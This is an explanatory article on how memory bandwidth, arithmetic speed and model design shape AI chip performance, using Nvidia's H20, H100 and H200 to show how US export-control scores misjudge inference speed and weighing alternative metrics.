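An H100 can perform about 295 operations at 16 bits in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). If a program does fewer operations per byte, some of the arithmetic units are idle, and adding more of them does not make the program faster. *Waypoint* (2026) predicts the same effect in ordinary processors. It models a future version of AMD's Zen 5 design with new AI instructions that raise the peak speed 8, 16 or 32 times, and finds that matrix multiplication speeds up by less because memory limits its speed.

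On-chip memory reduces the time arithmetic units spend waiting for data, because a chip that can hold larger tiles of a matrix close to those units reads each number from main memory fewer times. According to *SHIP*, a paper on fast inference systems, on-chip memory is much faster than the stacked memory beside a GPU but stores far less in the same space.

Better software can also make a chip faster without changing its score. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes software changes that doubled the output of the GLM-5.2 language model under heavy load and cut the typical wait for the first word from 28.6 seconds to 8.7.

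A model's design also affects how much data the chip has to read. For every new token, a language model reads stored records of the earlier tokens, in a step called attention. Nvidia's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* reports that attention takes up a growing share of inference time as texts get longer. Designers can reduce this reading by letting several parts of the attention step share one set of records.

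### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it reads from memory for every token. With a 2,000-token prompt and 16-bit weights, the chip performs about 2,000 operations for each byte of weights. That is far more than the 295 operations an H100 can perform in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes on that chip.

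In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the weights again for every token. If it serves one user, it performs one operation per byte it reads, and more than 99 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity is idle. Memory bandwidth therefore largely determines the speed of decode.

A company can produce more tokens per second by serving many users together, since one reading of the model's weights produces a token for each of them. But every user's records take up memory, and larger groups can make each user wait longer.

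Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured the power use of four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 requests at once. The chips used 90 percent of their rated power during prefill and 34 percent during decode.

The chips also reached 32 percent of their peak memory bandwidth during decode. An H100 reaches its full bandwidth only when it reads more than about a gigabyte at a time, and splitting a model among chips leaves much smaller pieces. The fixed delay in starting each calculation can then be as long as the read. Peak memory bandwidth is therefore a theoretical maximum, as TOPS is, and comparisons based on it can be wrong in the same way.

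### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS revised the rule in October 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20's score is just under 2,400, where the revised rule's second tier begins for a chip with such low performance density. Nvidia kept the H100's NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second and gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100. The 2022 rule would not have covered the H20 either, because its score is less than half of 4,800, even though its transfer rate is well above 600 gigabytes per second.

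A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits on either chip. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all of it:

H20: 70 GB / 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds

H100: 70 GB / 3,350 GB/s = 20.9 milliseconds

Either chip can do the arithmetic for that token in less than half a millisecond, while more weights arrive. The H20 therefore needs 16 percent less time per token. Reading a 2,000-token prompt takes 280 trillion operations, which the H100 does almost seven times as fast.

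The table also includes the H200, which has the same logic die as the H100, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia gave the H200 six stacks of more advanced memory instead of the H100's five. All times assume peak speeds and one user.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
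| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 0.95 s | 0.14 s | 0.14 s |
| Writing one token | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 14.6 ms |
| The prompt and a 500-token answer | 9.7 s | 10.6 s | 7.4 s |

The H200 has the same score as the H100 but generates text 43 percent faster. The H20 finishes the whole request slightly before the H100, and its lead would grow with a longer answer, such as the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may generate before its final answer. With a long prompt, the H100 finishes first. It takes about 3.5 seconds to process a 20,000-token document and generate a 100-token summary, while the H20 takes about 11.2 seconds.

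The comparison changes again when a company serves as many users as it can. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 eight-bit numbers per layer for each token. A user with 2,000 tokens of text then needs about 0.33 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s can hold the model and the stored numbers for about 1,700 such users, and generate about 9,100 tokens per second per chip. Eight H20s have memory for more users, but their slower arithmetic limits them to about 2,100 tokens per second per chip.

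If each user has 20,000 tokens of text, the same memory holds a tenth as many users, and the chips spend most of each step reading records. The H20 then generates about 1,100 tokens per second and the H100 about 910. These estimates cover only decode and ignore traffic between chips. They show that the H20 has an advantage only in jobs with few users or long texts. The score is a much better guide to speed for a popular chatbot with short conversations.

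The H20 is a poor chip for training. A training step uses each weight for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed matters most, and the H20 is less than half as fast as the A100 at arithmetic. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, described it as weaker than Nvidia's leading chips for training but suitable for inference.

### The license requirement of April 2025

The license requirement of April 9, 2025, covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government also restricted AMD's MI308, another accelerator for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs as US gov't chokes off*.

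Neither the 2022 threshold nor the 2023 revision limited a chip's memory bandwidth. The new requirement set no minimum arithmetic speed, so it could cover chips with very low scores. But its wording was even looser than that of the 2022 rule. Read literally, it would cover a switch chip that only directs traffic, because such a chip would match the H20's interconnect bandwidth. The government probably did not mean that. Nvidia also did not explain which combinations counted when it disclosed the requirement.

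The government cited the H20's potential use in supercomputers, not its speed at inference. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which starts at 100 petaflops for 64-bit arithmetic. The H20 performs only about one teraflop at 64 bits, so reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 chips. The definition's alternative threshold for 32-bit arithmetic is easier to reach, requiring about 4,500 chips.

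Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments, but it reported a charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter.

The government changed course in July 2025 and signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, BIS eased its review of H200 exports in the first public rule to set a memory bandwidth limit for whole AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make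 that year.

Sales also depended on the Chinese government. It restricted H200 imports to reduce reliance on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

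### Better chips under the same limits

Nvidia made the H20 by changing an existing design. Ning and Wentzlaff, two computer architects at Princeton University, studied what a designer could achieve by planning a chip around the rules from the start. They identified which chip features the rules limit, searched through many possible designs that comply, and estimated how fast each would run a large language model.

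Such a search needs a quick way to estimate performance, since nobody can build every candidate. The same research group had presented a tool for this a year earlier in *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make it faster to evaluate hardware designs for inference.

Ning and Wentzlaff's best compliant designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decode than a chip that the rules restrict. The larger gain at decode is to be expected, because a designer can add memory bandwidth for decode without raising the score, whereas the limit on total processing performance restricts the arithmetic that prefill depends on. Prefill still did not become slower, which suggests that the restricted chip had not made full use of its arithmetic units.

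The researchers then tested how well different limits predict performance. Designs with the same theoretical computing speed can take very different times to do the same job. When they combined computing speed with limits on a chip's architecture, the range of results became up to 42.4 times narrower. For example, if designs with the same theoretical speed took between 10 and 50 milliseconds for a task, narrowing the range that much would leave less than one millisecond between the fastest and slowest.

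A narrower range would let regulators restrict more of the chips that are fast at AI and fewer of the harmless ones. But 42.4 is the largest improvement the study found, not a typical one, and it applies to simulated inference. A limit that predicts inference well might predict training less well.

*Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning's doctoral thesis, describes the current rules as counterintuitive for chip architects. Architects normally try to make chips small because area costs money, but a larger area makes it easier to stay under the performance density limit. The thesis argues that regulators should start with the features that make a chip good at a particular job.

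### Specialized designs on older manufacturing processes

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometers, and a smaller number usually means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. *Defying Moore* argues that a well-designed chip made with an older 12-nanometer process can match the A100 and H100, which Nvidia's suppliers make with 7- and 5-nanometer processes.

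The argument starts from the time a program spends waiting. The article divides this time among tasks that depend on memory bandwidth, arithmetic and fixed delays, and calculates the total gain from a newer process as

speedup = 1 / (b/B + c/C + d/D).

Here b, c and d are the shares of running time that each kind of task takes, and B, C and D are the factors by which each gets faster. For a typical language model, the article uses shares of 26, 64 and 10 percent. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast and shortens the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but does not by itself change memory bandwidth. The result is

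1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

A chip with 14.5 times the peak arithmetic speed would therefore run the model only 2.9 times as fast. New chips usually have better memory as well, so the actual gap between generations is larger.

The article then models a 12-nanometer design called Galileo in two sizes. Galileo leaves out hardware that AI does not need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and moves data between the parts of the chip more efficiently than a GPU. The scores in the table come from the peak speeds in the article.

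| | Smaller Galileo | A100 | Larger Galileo | H100 plug-in card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5,184 | 4,992 | 9,440 | 12,104 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed relative to the Nvidia chip | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed relative to the Nvidia chip | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The smaller Galileo scores only 4 percent higher than the A100, but in the simulations it is more than twice as fast because its arithmetic units spend less time idle. A version slowed by 8 percent would have stayed below the 2022 limit of 4,800 and kept most of that advantage. The density test added in 2023 would cover that version, but neither rule applies to a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China without the American technology that BIS controls.

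The article compares simulations of Galileo with results from existing chips, so a real Galileo may well do worse. The larger version was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the program in the test that most resembles a modern language model. Neither version has enough memory for a 70-gigabyte model, and both need stacked memory, which the United States has also restricted. The article acknowledges that software is a significant hurdle for any new design.

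Other designers have gone further and built chips mainly for decode. Adiletta and colleagues propose one that would devote 70 to 80 percent of its power to memory, compared with 30 to 40 percent in systems like the H100. In their simulations, it answers up to 45 times as fast as an H100 system with the same power. Such a design has a low score for the power it uses because its speed comes from memory.

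### The case for peak speed

A chip's peak speed is easy to read from a data sheet and hard to dispute, while benchmark results depend on software. If BIS had rated chips by their speed on the GLM-5.2 model, the software changes that doubled the model's output would also have doubled the chips' ratings, perhaps years after an exporter had sold them.

Before the 2023 revision, Bill Drexel of CNAS, another Washington think tank, said that focusing only on computing power would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot" between computing power and interconnect bandwidth. But such a rule could also cover graphics chips for video games, so BIS later had to exempt many of them.

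The score can be calculated from a chip's data sheet, which is a good reason to prefer it to benchmarks but not to a limit on memory bandwidth, which manufacturers also publish. A bandwidth limit would also have classified some products better. The RTX 4090 gaming card scores higher than the A100, but its memory bandwidth is about 1,000 gigabytes per second, compared with at least 1,555 for the A100.

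However, BIS would have to decide which memory counts. Cerebras and Groq, another American chip designer, use on-chip memory as their main memory. A limit on attached memory would not cover their products, while a limit that included on-chip memory could cover almost any fast processor. A bandwidth figure also does not show how little data such chips can hold. According to Adiletta and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model takes four Cerebras wafers or hundreds of Groq processors.

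A more radical alternative would be to stop counting operations. *Back to Bits* (2025) extends Claude Shannon's theory of communication to computing and measures performance by how much information a machine processes. This could avoid disputes about number formats. But the amount of information depends on the data and the program, so an exporter would find it hard to calculate from a data sheet.

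The other main defense of using peak speed is that BIS was mostly worried about training. That was a reasonable priority in 2022, but inference has grown quickly since then. Nvidia said in May 2025 that the number of tokens AI systems generate had risen tenfold in a year. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts that inference for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, will become the main workload in AI data centers.

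Training now involves more inference, because developers often train reasoning models by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones. Generating those answers can take up much of the training time. Chip designers have responded to the growth of inference with separate products. Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for fast token generation, alongside its general-purpose Rubin system. A single score is a poor way to compare the two, because Nvidia designed them for different parts of the same job.

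Some critics think that no hardware limit can work for long. *Whack-a-Chip* points to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion parameters for each token. It argues that Tencent was able to build the model with H20s because better software and model design had made up for weaker chips. As these methods improve, a fixed limit on hardware allows increasingly capable AI.

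This is a strong argument against expecting a fixed threshold to keep a particular ability, such as recognizing faces or writing code, out of China. It is weaker against limits meant to preserve a lead, because American companies can use the same methods on faster chips. Chinese companies also bought $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in less than one quarter, which suggests that clever software cannot replace the hardware.
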